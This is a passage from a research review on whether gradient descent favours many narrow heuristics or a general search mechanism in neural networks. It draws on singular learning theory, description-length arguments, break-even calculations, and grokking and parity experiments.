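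They also tested the prediction that a network with a higher coefficient needs its parameters stored more precisely. They rounded the parameters of Pythia language models with up to 6.9 billion parameters to fewer and fewer possible values until the loss rose by 0.5. Over much of training, the precision a model needed rose almost linearly with its estimated coefficient (R² = 0.98, where 1 is a perfect fit). Both rose as training continued, so the models became harder to compress.

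This is good evidence that the estimates measure something real. But Urdshals and colleagues caution that the estimates are sensitive to the method's settings and probably differ from the true coefficients. The tolerance, a rise of 0.5 in the loss, is also large compared with what any rare heuristic contributes. A rule that saves 1 nat on one word fragment in a thousand lowers the average loss by only 0.001, so a model could lose 500 such rules before reaching the tolerance. The researchers found similar results with other tolerances, but they did not design the experiment to detect rare circuits.

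The estimate is also a single total for the whole network. Thousands of small circuits could have the same coefficient as one large mechanism, so this kind of measurement cannot show which a model contains.

Lakkapragada compared estimates with theory in smaller networks. In one experiment, the network had 100 inputs, 100 outputs and a middle layer of r neurons with no ReLU. It had 200r weights, but r² of them were redundant because the middle layer's signals can be mixed and unmixed freely. Theory therefore predicts a coefficient of r(200 − r)/2, half the number of remaining weights, and the estimates followed a similar curve. For regular models that fit polynomials, the estimates were lower than theory predicts. Lakkapragada suggests this is because the inputs covered only a narrow range, over which different polynomials can be hard to tell apart.

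### Error correction as a source of degeneracy

A parameter can also add less than ½ to the coefficient because the solution corrects the errors caused by changing the parameter. *Programs as Singularities* (2025) belongs to a line of work that translates computer programs into points in a continuous space, so that the shape of the loss around each point reflects the program's internal structure. Daniel Murfet, one of the researchers on the pentagon and hexagon study, worked through a simple example of how this applies to errors.

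In Murfet's example, a general-purpose machine runs a program by repeatedly reading its code, and each time it reads a certain symbol, it has a small probability ε of misreading it. This probability acts as a parameter. If one misreading spoils the output, the loss rises as ε², and the symbol adds ½ to the coefficient, like an ordinary parameter. If the program still gives the right answer after up to s misreadings, the loss rises more slowly at first, and the symbol adds at most 1/(s + 2), which is a third when the program tolerates one misreading and a quarter when it tolerates two.

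Two programs of the same length can therefore have different learning coefficients, and if they are otherwise equal, the idealized learner favors the one that corrects errors. A program that runs a computation three times and takes a majority vote does more work than one that runs it once, but it may be more degenerate.

This gives the argument from superposition some support that the calculation for rare circuits does not. The thresholds that stop interference from building up in a deep network could also remove the effects of small changes to the weights. If so, each weight in a network with superposition might add less than ½ to the coefficient, and the total could be well below half the number of parameters.

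However, interference and changes to the weights use up the same margin for error. Suppose a neuron stays off as long as its input is below 0.3. Without interference, changes to the weights can raise the input by up to 0.3 before the neuron switches on by mistake. If interference already contributes 0.2, only 0.1 is left. A network that packs in as many circuits as its thresholds allow would tolerate almost no change to its weights. Superposition would then raise degeneracy only if the network corrected errors more thoroughly than interference alone required.

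A drawback of error correction is that it requires extra layers, which have parameters too. It would also help a search procedure that reuses its own intermediate results, so it isn't exclusive to heuristics.

It is also unclear how far the example applies to neural networks. It concerns misread symbols in a program's code, and Murfet notes that nobody knows whether neural network training favors solutions that correct errors as they run. One possible sign that it does is "backup heads", attention heads in language models that take over a task when researchers disable the heads that normally do it. The tests for error correction between features in six open language models found only a small effect and measured responses to changes in activations, not weights.

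### Degenerate does not always mean simple

People usually care whether a bag of heuristics is more degenerate than an optimizer because they expect degenerate solutions to be simple and simple solutions to generalize to new inputs. Joar Skalse, an AI safety researcher, argues in *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory* that the theory does not establish this connection.

Skalse's example is a machine that fits polynomials using more parameters than it needs. Each coefficient is a product of several parameters, so many parameter settings give the same curve. Skalse argues that if the parameters are arranged suitably, they can have more freedom to vary without changing the curve when the polynomial is complicated than when it is simple, even if both polynomials fit the training data equally well. The machine would then tend to learn the complicated polynomial and generalize badly, even though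 it satisfies all the theory's assumptions.

Murfet was not sure that this particular machine behaves as Skalse describes, but agreed that it is possible to build one that does. In Murfet's view, the learning coefficient measures how hard it is to refine an almost correct solution within a particular network, and was never meant to measure how simple a function is in the abstract. The same function can therefore have a low coefficient in one architecture and a high one in another. *Geometry of Program Synthesis* connects the coefficient to the length of the shortest program for a task, but this length only limits how high the coefficient can be, so a solution with a low coefficient need not have a short program.

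Murfet and Skalse largely agree on what the theory has and has not explained. Murfet thinks it comes close to explaining how a network with more parameters than examples can generalize at all. But it doesn't yet explain why neural networks in particular do so well on real data, and Murfet conceded that some popular accounts had given the impression that it does. Skalse thinks low coefficients probably do go with simple functions in neural networks, but objects that this is an extra assumption about how a network's parameters correspond to functions, and that most of the explanation depends on it.

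Skalse also criticizes the theory's reliance on unlimited data. Older theories already explain why networks generalize well with enough data, so the hard question is how they do it with limited data. The same concern applies to rare heuristics. However large the dataset, some heuristics will have been useful only a few dozen times, and the approximation behind the free energy formula is poor for those.

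If Skalse is right, the length of a maze solver's code is weak evidence about its coefficient. A long list of rules can be easier to express in a network with a fixed number of layers than a short program is. One would have to compare the two solutions in the same architecture to find out which is more degenerate.

Lakkapragada made a related comparison on a wave-fitting task, between a wide ReLU network that memorized the examples and a small linear model built from waves, which generalized. The memorizing network had the lower estimated coefficient, which shows that a network can memorize its examples and still be more degenerate than a model that has learned the underlying pattern. Lakkapragada did not present the full results, and the two networks had different architectures, so the comparison does not show which solution a single network would tend to learn.

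## When does one general mechanism cost less than many heuristics?

A general mechanism has a shorter description than a set of heuristics once a task needs enough separate heuristics. Each new heuristic lengthens the set's description, while the general mechanism's description stays nearly the same length however many cases it covers. In the worked example below, the two descriptions are equally long at about 1,600 heuristics. Superposition does not change that number, but it can let a network hold a set of heuristics that would otherwise be too large for it. Experiments on small networks do show crossovers of this kind, although most compare memorized answers with general methods, not heuristics with search.

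### The compression argument

Hubinger and colleagues argue that an optimizer is a compressed way of producing complicated behavior, because its parameters only have to encode how to search for that behavior. An optimizer also has fewer facts to store if it can infer the important ones about its surroundings as it runs. For example, a route planner that reads speed limits from a map in its input does not need to store them in its weights.

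A simple model in the same paper shows why the variety of tasks matters. Training can supply a fixed total amount of optimization, P. Producing a network that does an amount x of its own optimization on each task uses up f(x) of this total. Training then has to spread the remainder over N unrelated tasks, so the amount that each task receives is

x + (P − f(x))/N.

Suppose the total tuning budget, P, is 1,000 units, and it takes 500 of them to produce a network that does 10 units of optimization on each task. The remaining 500 are divided among the tasks. With 20 tasks, each task gets 10 + 25 = 35 units this way, compared with 50 from direct tuning. The two approaches are equal at 50 tasks. With 100 tasks, each task gets 15 units with the optimizer and 10 with direct tuning. More tasks favor the optimizer because it does its full 10 units on every task, while the tuning budget is divided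 among them.

John Wentworth's version of the argument uses volume in parameter space instead of description length. *Gradient descent doesn’t select for inner search* quotes his conclusion that we can probably rule out "a spread of situationally-activated computations", because it is much less compact than a search procedure with a simple objective. Neither version depends on the number of neurons, so superposition doesn't undermine them.

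### Search on a fixed budget

A procedure with a short description can take a very long time to run. Ivan Vendrov's extreme example is bogosort, which shuffles a list at random until it is in order. It is probably the shortest sorting procedure to describe, but it is useless for long lists.

Vendrov objects that the compression argument treats training like a human programmer looking for the shortest program that solves a problem exactly. Training instead works within a fixed budget of computation and memory, and search would use up part of it. Vendrov's example budget allows 50 sequential steps, 100 million multiplications and additions per step, and 100 kilobytes of memory for intermediate results.

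With that budget, a planner that extends its routes from the starting point by one intersection per step could not find a route more than 50 intersections long. A shorter description of the planner would not raise that limit. Superposition lets a network fit more heuristics into the same width, but it does not add depth, which limits how long a search can run.

Vendrov allowed for several exceptions. Randomized mazes, for example, have few regularities for heuristics to exploit, so a bias towards simplicity could be decisive and the network might learn to search. Evolved designs also had to fit into a genome, which favored designs with short descriptions. Current training lacks this pressure, though future methods might have a similar bottleneck. The objection also concerns only search, so gradient descent might still favor goal-directed control, like that of a thermostat that compares the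 current temperature with a target.

Part of the disagreement is about what counts as search. Vendrov means a process that evaluates many candidates before choosing one, while Wentworth means any procedure that can solve a broad class of problems. Wentworth points out that people solve hard problems mostly by thinking about subproblems and analogies. A procedure like that might evaluate only a few dozen candidates, so the objection that search takes too much computation is weaker against it.

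### Small weights and short programs

The compression argument requires training to favor short descriptions, but weight decay directly favors only small weights. Vladimir Nesov argued in the comments on Vendrov's post that training can favor short descriptions without measuring their length. On his account, simple behaviors fill more of the parameter space, so a process that starts at a random point and selects by behavior is more likely to find a simple behavior.

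Vendrov replied with the example of a network made of a single square matrix of weights. Some matrices do something simple, such as discarding part of the input. Each simple behavior can take up more of the space of possible weights than any one complicated behavior. But a random matrix almost certainly does something complicated, with no description shorter than the list of its weights. A simple behavior can therefore be more likely than any particular alternative and still be very unlikely overall. Nesov's argument works only if the training data eliminate most of the complicated alternatives.

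Lucius Bushnaq thought the two might be nearly equivalent because a penalty on large weights also penalizes sending information from one part of a network to another. This should leave the network with fewer independent features and a broader region of good settings.

*Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity* (Musat, 2026) proves that small weights and short descriptions are closely related in networks that apply the same layers repeatedly and store each weight with a fixed precision. The Kolmogorov complexity of a function, K, is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes it. Musat proved that the smallest possible weight norm, in suitable units, approaches K/log₂K as K grows.

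A network with a small norm has few nonzero weights. Each weight has limited precision, so its value holds little information, and most of the information is in the positions of the nonzero weights. For a function whose shortest program is a million bits long, the formula gives about 50,000 nonzero weights, each storing about 20 bits through its position.

This supports the compression argument for networks that can loop, but most networks apply each layer only once. For a common type of these networks, *Deep Learning as a Convex Paradigm of Computation* (Jacot, 2025) connects a weighted norm of the parameters to the size of the smallest circuit that approximates the function. A program can repeat an instruction a thousand times with almost no increase in length, while a circuit without loops needs a thousand copies. A preference for small weights in such a network therefore doesn't favor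 search the way a preference for short programs does, which supports Vendrov's conclusion.

A language model that reasons in writing is closer to Musat's case, because it feeds its own output back in as input. Musat expects the theorem to hold for most looped networks that can run any program. But the theorem describes only the best possible solution, not the one that training finds. For example, in an experiment on an algorithmic task in *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning*, an objective based on description length favored a simple solution that generalized well, but standard training methods failed to find it from a random start.

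### From volume to description length

Bushnaq's 2025 post *From SLT to AIT* makes the link between volume and description length precise for an idealized learner. SLT is singular learning theory, and AIT is algorithmic information theory, which studies the shortest programs for producing data. The learner initially assigns equal probability to every parameter setting in some bounded region.

Suppose one of these settings gives a good predictor. Some nearby settings give almost the same predictions, with log-probabilities that differ by at most ε on every possible input. Let C be the logarithm, in base 2, of the whole region's volume divided by the volume of these matching settings. After n examples, Bushnaq's bound is

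learner's total error ≤ predictor's total error + C + nε,

with all errors in bits.

The proof uses the fact that the learner's prediction averages over all the settings, weighted by how well they have predicted so far. Ignoring every setting outside the matching region can only lower the probability the learner assigned to the data. The matching region began with a share 2^−C of the total probability, so the learner assigns the data at least 2^−C times the probability the predictor does, apart from the tolerance. If C is 10,000 bits, this factor adds an average of at most 0.01 bits of loss per prediction over a million predictions.

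C is also a description length, because it is the number of bits needed to pick out the matching region. The code that Urdshals and colleagues constructed uses the same idea. Unlike the usual results of singular learning theory, Bushnaq's bound doesn't require the training and test data to come from the same distribution, so it can cover bridge closures that never occurred in training. The learner may still make up to C bits of extra errors before it predicts as well as a planner that can search for a way around.

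The bound doesn't show that a search procedure has a smaller C than a bag of heuristics. That would require a connection between volume in a neural network and the length of programs, which Bushnaq stated as two conjectures. The first is that a learner using programs with limited time and memory can predict about as well as one using a neural network, apart from a penalty for describing the network's architecture and parameters. The second is the reverse, that a neural network learner can predict about as well as any such program, apart from a penalty for the program and for a machine to run it.

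Neither conjecture has a proof. Bushnaq thinks that something like the first is true and that the second is probably false for networks in general. The second might hold for networks that can simulate a general-purpose computer, but Bushnaq tried and failed to prove it for transformers that reason in writing.

The difficulty was in the unused weights. If a program is shorter than the maximum length, the leftover bits can take any value without affecting the result, but a network's spare neurons are more constrained. They need a negative constant to stay off, and their other weights must be small enough not to overcome it. Each bit of program therefore takes more than one bit to specify in the network. The compression argument depends on the second conjecture, because it infers that a search procedure should fill a large volume from the fact that its program is short. Musat's partial results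 are also discouraging. In very wide networks with independently random weights, either almost no networks have a small norm or almost all of them never produce any output.

### A break-even at 1,600 rules

Suppose a route planner could use N rules, each with 128 parameters and its own 1,000 training trips. By the formula for rarely used circuits, each rule costs 442 nats. Suppose a general mechanism could give equally good directions with 100,000 parameters, all active on every trip. It would cost 50,000 times the natural logarithm of the total number of trips.

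| Number of rules | Number of trips | Cost of the rules in nats | Cost of the general mechanism in nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 500,000 | 221,000 | 656,000 |
| 1,000 | 1,000,000 | 442,000 | 691,000 |
| 1,600 | 1,600,000 | 707,000 | 714,000 |
| 10,000 | 10,000,000 | 4,421,000 | 806,000 |

Going from 1,000 rules to 10,000 multiplies the cost of the bag of heuristics by ten. It raises the cost of the general mechanism by only 17%, because the additional data determine its parameters more precisely. The costs are equal at about 1,617 rules. Comparing parameter counts alone would put the break-even at 100,000/128, or about 780 rules. The actual break-even is higher because each rule is active on only 1,000 trips, so each of its parameters costs roughly half as much as one in the general mechanism.

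A layer of 4,096 neurons can hold up to 512 heuristics of eight neurons each without superposition, and together they cost less than the general mechanism. Between 512 and about 1,600 heuristics, the full set still costs less, but it fits only if the heuristics share neurons. Above about 1,600, the full set costs more than the general mechanism, even if superposition lets it fit.

Superposition changes the preferred solution over a narrower range than this, because a network can also use an incomplete bag. As before, suppose a rule lowers the loss by 1 nat each time it applies, so leaving it out adds 1,000 nats to the total loss. If a task has 800 rules and only 512 fit, the incomplete bag has a combined cost of 514,000 nats, still less than the general mechanism's 680,000. The general mechanism's combined cost becomes lower at about 975 rules, so superposition changes the idealized learner's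 solution only from there to about 1,617 rules.

Even that range assumes that 1,600 rules can share the layer. The noise threshold from the experiment with hand-coded rotations suggests a limit of about 1,050 at this width. With that limit, the upper end of the range falls to about 1,290 rules.

### What moves the break-even

The calculation makes several assumptions:

- Every rule has 128 parameters, all of them matter, and they include whatever decides when the rule applies.
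- Each trip uses exactly one rule, and the rules have nothing in common.
- All 100,000 parameters of the general mechanism matter on every trip.
- The two solutions have the same loss, and sharing neurons causes no extra errors.
- Sharing neurons doesn't change how many of the weights are free.
- The smaller terms in the free energy formula cancel out.
- The learner is the idealized one, so it can reach either solution.

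Some of these assumptions matter much more than others. The next table changes one at a time.

| Change | Break-even number of rules |
|---|---|
| No change | 1,600 |
| General mechanism has 10,000 parameters | 130 |
| General mechanism has 1,000,000 parameters | 19,000 |
| All the rules share half of their parameters | 3,400 |
| General mechanism needs a separate rule for a tenth of the cases | 1,800 |
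| General mechanism is worse by 0.1 nats per trip | 2,100 |
| Each rule applies to 10,000 trips instead of 1,000 | 1,400 |

The size of the general mechanism matters most, and nobody knows how many parameters a useful search procedure takes up in a real network. If translating the mechanism's program into weights tripled its size to 300,000 parameters, the break-even point would rise to about 5,250 rules. Bushnaq's difficulty with unused neurons makes some increase plausible, but doesn't support a factor of three in particular.

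A bag of heuristics is also much smaller when the heuristics share parts. If every driving rule uses the same circuit to recognize the destination's district, the network needs only one copy of that circuit. If half of each rule is shared, the bag is about half as large. Sharing also makes the bag more general. Llama-3.1-8B, for example, uses the same addition neurons for both numbers and months. With enough sharing, there is no clear line between a bag of heuristics with common parts and a general mechanism with some special cases.

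Exceptions reduce the advantage of a general mechanism. A search procedure might handle nearly all trips but fail to account for a bridge that floods every spring. Each exception needs its own rule, which adds to the resources the general solution requires, so it must cover more cases before it uses fewer resources than separate heuristics. The solution that uses the fewest resources may well combine a general mechanism for the common pattern with heuristics for the exceptions.

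Differences in accuracy matter more when the same situations keep recurring. A 442-nat rule that applies to 1,000 trips adds 0.442 nats per trip. If the general mechanism's directions are worse than the rules' by more than this on average, the rules have the lower total no matter how many the task needs. With 10,000 uses per rule, an advantage of 0.06 nats per trip is enough. Data from new situations favors the general mechanism, while more data from familiar situations favors whichever solution is more accurate.

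### Crossovers in grokking

Grokking, the delayed switch from memorization to a general rule, is the best-known example of such a crossover. *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (Varma, Shah and colleagues, 2023) proposes that the switch happens because weight decay favors the circuit that can give equally confident answers with a smaller weight norm. A memorizing circuit needs larger weights for each new example, but a general one does not, so the general circuit has the smaller norm above some critical number of examples.

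Experiments on small transformers compared networks that learned to add numbers modulo 113 with networks trained on random labels, which can only be memorized. As the number of training examples grew, the memorizing networks needed a larger weight norm to reach a given level of confidence, while the norm needed by networks that had learned the general rule stayed the same.

The theory also predicted two behaviors that nobody had reported. In "ungrokking", a network that has learned the general rule returns to memorizing if training continues on a small enough subset of the data. Varma and colleagues saw test accuracy fall from 100% to nearly zero, and the dataset size at which it fell did not depend on the strength of weight decay. In "semi-grokking", the two circuits are about equally efficient and test accuracy settles between these extremes. At least 6 of 200 training runs near the critical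 dataset size clearly showed this, including one that ended at 83%.

This is good evidence for the asymmetry, but Varma and colleagues note that their explanation assumes there are no circuits between the two kinds. A driving rule that covers 1,000 trips is an intermediate circuit, since it is more general than a memorized answer and less general than a search. With many such circuits, the change might be gradual. Grokking also sometimes occurs without weight decay, so efficiency cannot be the whole explanation.

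Tian (2025) explains ungrokking differently in *Provable Scaling Laws of Feature Emergence from Learning Dynamics of Grokking*. In this account, the data determine which solutions are stable, so a network trained on a smaller dataset may return to memorization because there is no longer a stable general solution nearby. When both memorizing and general solutions are stable, the learning rate can determine which one the network reaches.

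In *The Complexity Dynamics of Grokking*, DeMoss, Sapora and colleagues estimated a network's description length, a measure of complexity, during grokking. They simplified the weights as far as possible without changing the loss much, then compressed them with an ordinary file-compression program. The compressed size rose while the network memorized and fell as it generalized. Networks trained without regularization never generalized, and their compressed size stayed high.

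In *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory*, Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern in the estimated learning coefficient. They trained networks with 1,024 neurons to add numbers modulo 53, using 100 random starts. On average, the coefficient peaked before the networks generalized, then declined.

Their theory does not fully explain the decline. For networks of this size, it gives a coefficient of at most about 27,000 for memorization with the first layer frozen, but about 81,000 for a typical general solution that uses every neuron. The general solution's coefficient would fall below the memorization limit only if it effectively used fewer than about 340 neurons. The comparison is rough because freezing the first layer leaves out its parameters. In their experiments, the final coefficient also rose in proportion to the network's width,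 even though networks of every width generalized. A general mechanism may therefore have a higher coefficient in a wider network, which would raise the break-even point.

### Counting tasks

*Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* (Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025) came closer to varying the number of heuristics directly. Each input to the transformers was a series of examples generated by a hidden formula with eight coefficients, and the network had to predict the next value. A network trained on M formulas could memorize them and work out which one fit the examples, or it could learn a general method for estimating any formula from the examples alone.

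With up to 128 formulas, fully trained networks behaved as if they had memorized them. With 362 or more, they used the general method, and with 182 or 256 they fell in between. As the number of formulas grew, the estimated learning coefficient of the memorizing networks rose above that of the general method, and memorization's advantage in accuracy shrank. Both changes fit the break-even calculation.

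The fit is imperfect in two ways. The memorizing networks' coefficient stopped rising once there were more than 32 formulas, perhaps because the networks had not memorized the rest exactly. The idealized learner should eventually return to memorization for any number of formulas, because memorization remains slightly more accurate, but networks trained on 362 or more formulas never did. Carroll and colleagues could not determine why.

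*In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) found the same tradeoff in three kinds of task, including classification and estimating the contents of an urn. A model with only three adjustable parameters, based on a tradeoff between accuracy and complexity, predicted the transformers' outputs almost perfectly across training. It also predicted that the time before a network switches from the general method to memorization grows faster than linearly with the number of tasks.

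A network that memorizes formulas doesn't necessarily have a bag of heuristics, because it may use one procedure to compare the examples with every stored formula. Each new formula might then add only eight numbers and no new circuit. The general method solves only one kind of problem, so it isn't a general-purpose optimizer. These experiments support the claim that a longer list takes more capacity, but they provide little evidence about the point at which search would take less capacity than heuristics.

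### Simplicity and the amount of data

In *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026) tested whether description length predicts when a network will switch from one feature to another. In their theory, a solution's total length is the number of bits needed to describe it plus the number needed to correct its predictions on all the examples. A solution that takes 5,000 more bits to describe but saves 0.05 bits per example has the shorter total length once there are more than 100,000 examples.

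Their networks had to decide whether a handwritten digit was small or large. The shape of the digit determined the answer, apart from some noise. In one set of experiments, the digit's color was a simpler but less reliable clue. In another, a small watermark was a very reliable clue, but only for a network that had memorized a long list of patterns.

As the amount of data grew, the networks switched from color to shape in the first case and from shape to watermarks in the second. A longer list of watermarks delayed the second switch, as the theory predicted. Across all experiments, the predicted and observed switching points had a correlation of 0.976. The networks switched gradually, using both features for a while, whereas the theory covers only solutions that rely on a single feature.

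Marty and colleagues measured how simple a feature was by training a network on that feature alone and adding up its extra errors while it was still learning. By this measure, a simple feature is one that a network learns from few examples, which may not be the one with the shortest program. A search procedure with little code could still count as complex if networks need a lot of data to learn it. The switch to watermarks also shows that more data doesn't always lead to the more general solution. The shape of a digit works for any image, but once the networks had enough data, they relied on the memorized list because it was more accurate.

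## Which kind of solution does gradient descent reach first?

Gradient descent tends to reach solutions built from parts that are useful on their own. This favors heuristics over a general mechanism that does nothing until all its parts are in place, even if the mechanism would be more efficient once complete. But a general mechanism that helps slightly even when incomplete could have the advantage, because it improves the network's answers on far more examples than any one heuristic does.

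### The low-hanging fruit prior

Vaintrob and Rimsky made the case for heuristics in a 2023 post, *The Low-Hanging Fruit Prior and sloped valleys in the loss landscape*. Gradient descent follows the slope of the loss at the network's current parameters, even if a better solution lies elsewhere. Once a useful circuit has formed, refining it or adding another is usually easier than replacing it, even if the replacement would be simpler. Training therefore collects small circuits that each reduce the loss, starting with the easiest to find.

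Suppose two algorithms have 20 parameters each and work equally well. One consists of two circuits with ten parameters each, and either circuit reduces the loss by itself. The other is a single circuit that does nothing useful until all 20 parameters are right. If each parameter had two possible settings and training worked by guessing, finding each small circuit would take at most 1,024 guesses, or 2,048 for both, while finding the large circuit could take up to 1,048,576.

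The same count can favor a less simple solution. Finding three ten-parameter circuits separately would take at most 3,072 guesses, while finding one 15-parameter circuit with no useful parts would take up to 32,768. Training would probably find the three small circuits first, even though they have twice as many parameters in total. Gradient descent doesn't guess at random, so these figures only illustrate why useful parts matter.

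Vaintrob and Rimsky don't think this rules out complicated algorithms. Later circuits can use the outputs of earlier ones, so a network could build a long sequential procedure through many small improvements.

### Learning the same answer twice

One experiment used images that combined a handwritten digit with a pattern. The digit and the pattern always had the same label, so a network could classify the images by recognizing digits or by memorizing patterns. The two tasks were about equally complex, and the network learned both at similar rates.

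Learning the second method lowers the loss because the first is imperfect. Suppose each method is certain of the right answer on 90% of images and guesses uniformly among ten labels on the rest, giving an average loss of 0.23 nats. If the two methods fail independently, a network that uses both has to guess on only 1% of images, and its average loss is 0.023 nats. Vaintrob and Rimsky saw roughly this tenfold difference when they changed the weights to disable one method.

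They also mapped the loss around the trained network. Settings that used only one method lay in a narrow canyon, whose floor sloped down towards the settings that used both. The researchers had expected a flat floor, where training might stop after the network learned one method. The slope explains how a network can learn one method and then continue to the next.

A second experiment fits the theory less well. A network trained on modular addition formed several circuits, each giving partial information about the answer. The circuits formed in sequence, but two or three often appeared at nearly the same time. A purely greedy process should usually produce them one by one. Neither experiment used a task that the network could solve with either heuristics or a search procedure.

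### A short program with no useful parts

Parity is a clear example of a task with a simple solution that gradient descent can't find. Each input is a string of bits, and the right answer is 1 if a fixed, secret set of positions contains an odd number of ones, and 0 otherwise.

A small network can compute this by combining the secret bits in pairs. Each step is an XOR, which gives 1 if its two inputs differ, and six rounds of XORs are enough for 50 bits. Finding the secret positions is also easy with algebra. Each example gives one equation about which positions matter, and for strings of 100 bits, 200 examples are almost always enough to find them all.

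*The subset parity learning problem*, a post by Vaintrob, explains why gradient descent fails anyway. Suppose the secret positions are 3, 8 and 20, and a network has learned the parity of positions 3 and 8. Its answer is still right only half the time, because the bit at position 20 reverses the correct answer on half the inputs. Learning two of the three positions therefore lowers the loss no more than learning none.

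With 100 bits, there are about 10³⁰ possible sets of positions. For almost all of them, the part of the gradient that points towards the right answer shrinks by a factor of about 10¹⁵, so the randomness of the training examples hides it. The proof covers any network of practical size and any other method that learns only from noisy averages over examples. It doesn't depend on unproved assumptions about which problems are hard for computers.

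The proof requires the secret set to be chosen at random from all possible sets. If the set contains three of the 100 positions, there are only 161,700 possible sets, and ordinary networks can learn the answer. The training they need grows steeply with the number of secret positions.

Parity also shows that a simplicity measure can favor a solution that gradient descent doesn't find. In *A circuit prior in NN-bayes*, Hänni and Vaintrob present a proof that, under certain conditions, Bayesian learning on neural networks favors functions that a small circuit can compute. The idealized learner in singular learning theory is Bayesian. When a reader asked whether this meant a network could learn the parity of 1,000 bits, the answer was "yes for bayesian learning, no for gradient descent".

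Gradient descent can learn parity if training also rewards the intermediate steps. With four bits, for example, the network has to output the parity of each pair as well as of all four. In early experiments of this kind with 16 bits, networks first learned the parities of groups of four and eight, then combined them. *Transformers Provably Solve Parity* (2024) explains theoretically how transformers learn parity when trained on written chains of reasoning.

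Whether this matters for ordinary training depends on how many real tasks resemble parity. One commenter on Vaintrob's post thought parity seemed pathological, though other natural problems might share its difficulty. Vaintrob was also unsure. Most of the human thinking that researchers understand is highly parallel, but some human thinking may consist of long computations that give no useful partial results.

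A route planner's search procedure may or may not be learnable in small, useful steps. Searching two intersections ahead may already give better directions than searching one ahead, so training could extend the search gradually. But a circuit that scores complete routes is useless until another circuit generates routes for it to score.

### Is deep learning a cheap form of Solomonoff induction?

Solomonoff induction is an idealized way to make predictions. It averages over all the programs that fit the data so far, giving much more weight to short programs than to long ones. No computer can carry it out exactly. Lucius Bushnaq gave a talk suggesting that training a large network might be a very rough approximation of it, because simple functions fill far more of the parameter space than complicated ones. Hänni and Vaintrob objected, and the three published their exchange as *Deep Learning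 is cheap Solomonoff induction?*

Vaintrob objected that gradient descent favors efficient solutions only among those close to what the network already does, and that a solution also needs a "learning story", a series of learnable steps leading to it from a typical starting point. Bushnaq agreed that this matters a great deal and said the talk was deliberately simplified. Bushnaq's later error bound, in *From SLT to AIT*, applies to Bayesian learning, not gradient descent.

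Hänni gave the wheel as an example of a simple idea that evolution struggles to invent, because evolution works through small local changes, whereas people can think about what they need. Bushnaq replied that local steps can lead a long way, because what someone has already learned affects which problem they work on next. For example, a car designer might first imagine wheels that turn by themselves, then work from that design to a car with an engine. They disagreed mainly about how much local learning can achieve.

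Hänni also suggested that trained networks might, like Solomonoff induction, combine many predictors instead of choosing the best one. Networks that learn certain algebraic operations seem to add together many small circuits, each only slightly better than chance. If 1,000 circuits each answered a yes-or-no question correctly 52% of the time and made independent mistakes, a majority vote would be right about 90% of the time. Hänni thought real circuits might do better than independent ones, because training would select circuits that compensate for each other's errors.

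Such a network could look like a bag of heuristics, but superposition would do little to make it smaller. The circuits all run on every input, so they lack the sparsity that lets circuits share neurons with little interference.

In a later comment, Hänni argued that Bayesian learning and gradient descent are usually completely different learning algorithms, and that it isn't clear whether Bayesian learning on networks generalizes as well as gradient descent. If it doesn't, the amount of parameter space that simple functions fill can't fully explain why deep learning works.

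### How superposition could protect early heuristics

Superposition could strengthen the tendency to keep whatever training finds first, because sharing neurons lets a network add new heuristics without removing old ones. This is an inference, since no experiment has compared heuristics with a search procedure in networks with different amounts of superposition. Vaintrob and Rimsky expect that new circuits may overwrite old ones once circuits begin to use up the available parameters. If each circuit needed its own neurons, a network could run out of neurons long before then.

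The heuristics that remain leave less error for a general mechanism to correct. In the example with digits and patterns, a perfect general method would lower the loss by 2.3 nats if the network were only guessing, by 0.23 nats if it already used one of the imperfect methods, and by 0.023 nats if it used both. The general method would be just as complicated in each case, but the benefit of learning it would be a hundred times smaller in the last case than in the first, and the gradients that could build it would be much weaker.

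This protection is limited because superposition doesn't reduce the number of parameters each circuit needs. As circuits fill the weights, interference grows, and improving one circuit is more likely to damage another. A general mechanism that replaced many heuristics would then have the added benefit of freeing some of their weights.

Superposition may also change the order in which a network learns. In *Superposition unifies power-law training dynamics*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained small networks to reproduce 1,024 features, some much more common than others. Networks with a separate dimension for each feature learned the common features first and had learned only about 400 by the middle of training. Networks with 512 shared dimensions learned all the features in parallel. In one comparison, doubling the training time reduced the removable part of the loss by roughly half in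 networks with superposition, but by only about 6% in those without it. The networks with superposition later reached a plateau because they had too few dimensions to reproduce all the features accurately.

This complicates the idea that training picks up the easiest improvements one at a time. But the researchers imposed the superposition by assigning each feature a fixed random direction. The networks also only had to rescale features, so the experiment doesn't show whether whole circuits would form in parallel.

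### Competition and forgetting

Language models show signs of competition early in training. In *Training Dynamics Underlying Language Model Scaling Laws*, Mircea, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) studied models with 14 million to 7 billion parameters. The loss fell quickly at first, then its decline slowed abruptly, mainly because better predictions on some word fragments came with worse predictions on others.

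Before the slowdown, every 100 units of measured change in the loss on individual fragments included about 75 units of improvement and 25 of worsening, a net improvement of 50. Afterwards, the split was about 52.5 to 47.5, a net improvement of only 5. Larger models reached a lower loss before they slowed down, and improved faster afterwards.

This fits the idea that circuits compete as a network fills up, but it isn't direct evidence, because the researchers didn't measure superposition. Gradients from different examples already conflicted strongly at the start of training, before the models had learned much, so a shortage of space is unlikely to be the only cause.

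Research on continual learning, where a network learns several tasks in turn, tests more directly whether new learning destroys old features. In *Sparsity, Superposition, and Forgetting*, Wasilewski, Woźniak and colleagues (2026) trained small networks on artificial tasks while replaying some earlier examples. Rarer features overlapped more, but overlap alone didn't cause forgetting. Strong features tended to survive even when they shared directions with many others, and features were most vulnerable when they were both weak and heavily overlapped. This suggests that a well-established heuristic could survive in a network whose features overlap heavily, but one that had only begun to form might not.

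*Putting a Face to Forgetting* (Masip, van de Ven and colleagues, 2026) analyzes a simple model in which later parts of a network read features from a shared layer. If a new task doesn't activate an old feature, gradient descent doesn't change that feature. By the same reasoning, a rule about the iron bridge would stay unchanged while a planner trained on trips that never activated the rule. Weight decay could still weaken it, but ordinary training would also include the bridge from time to time and strengthen the rule again.

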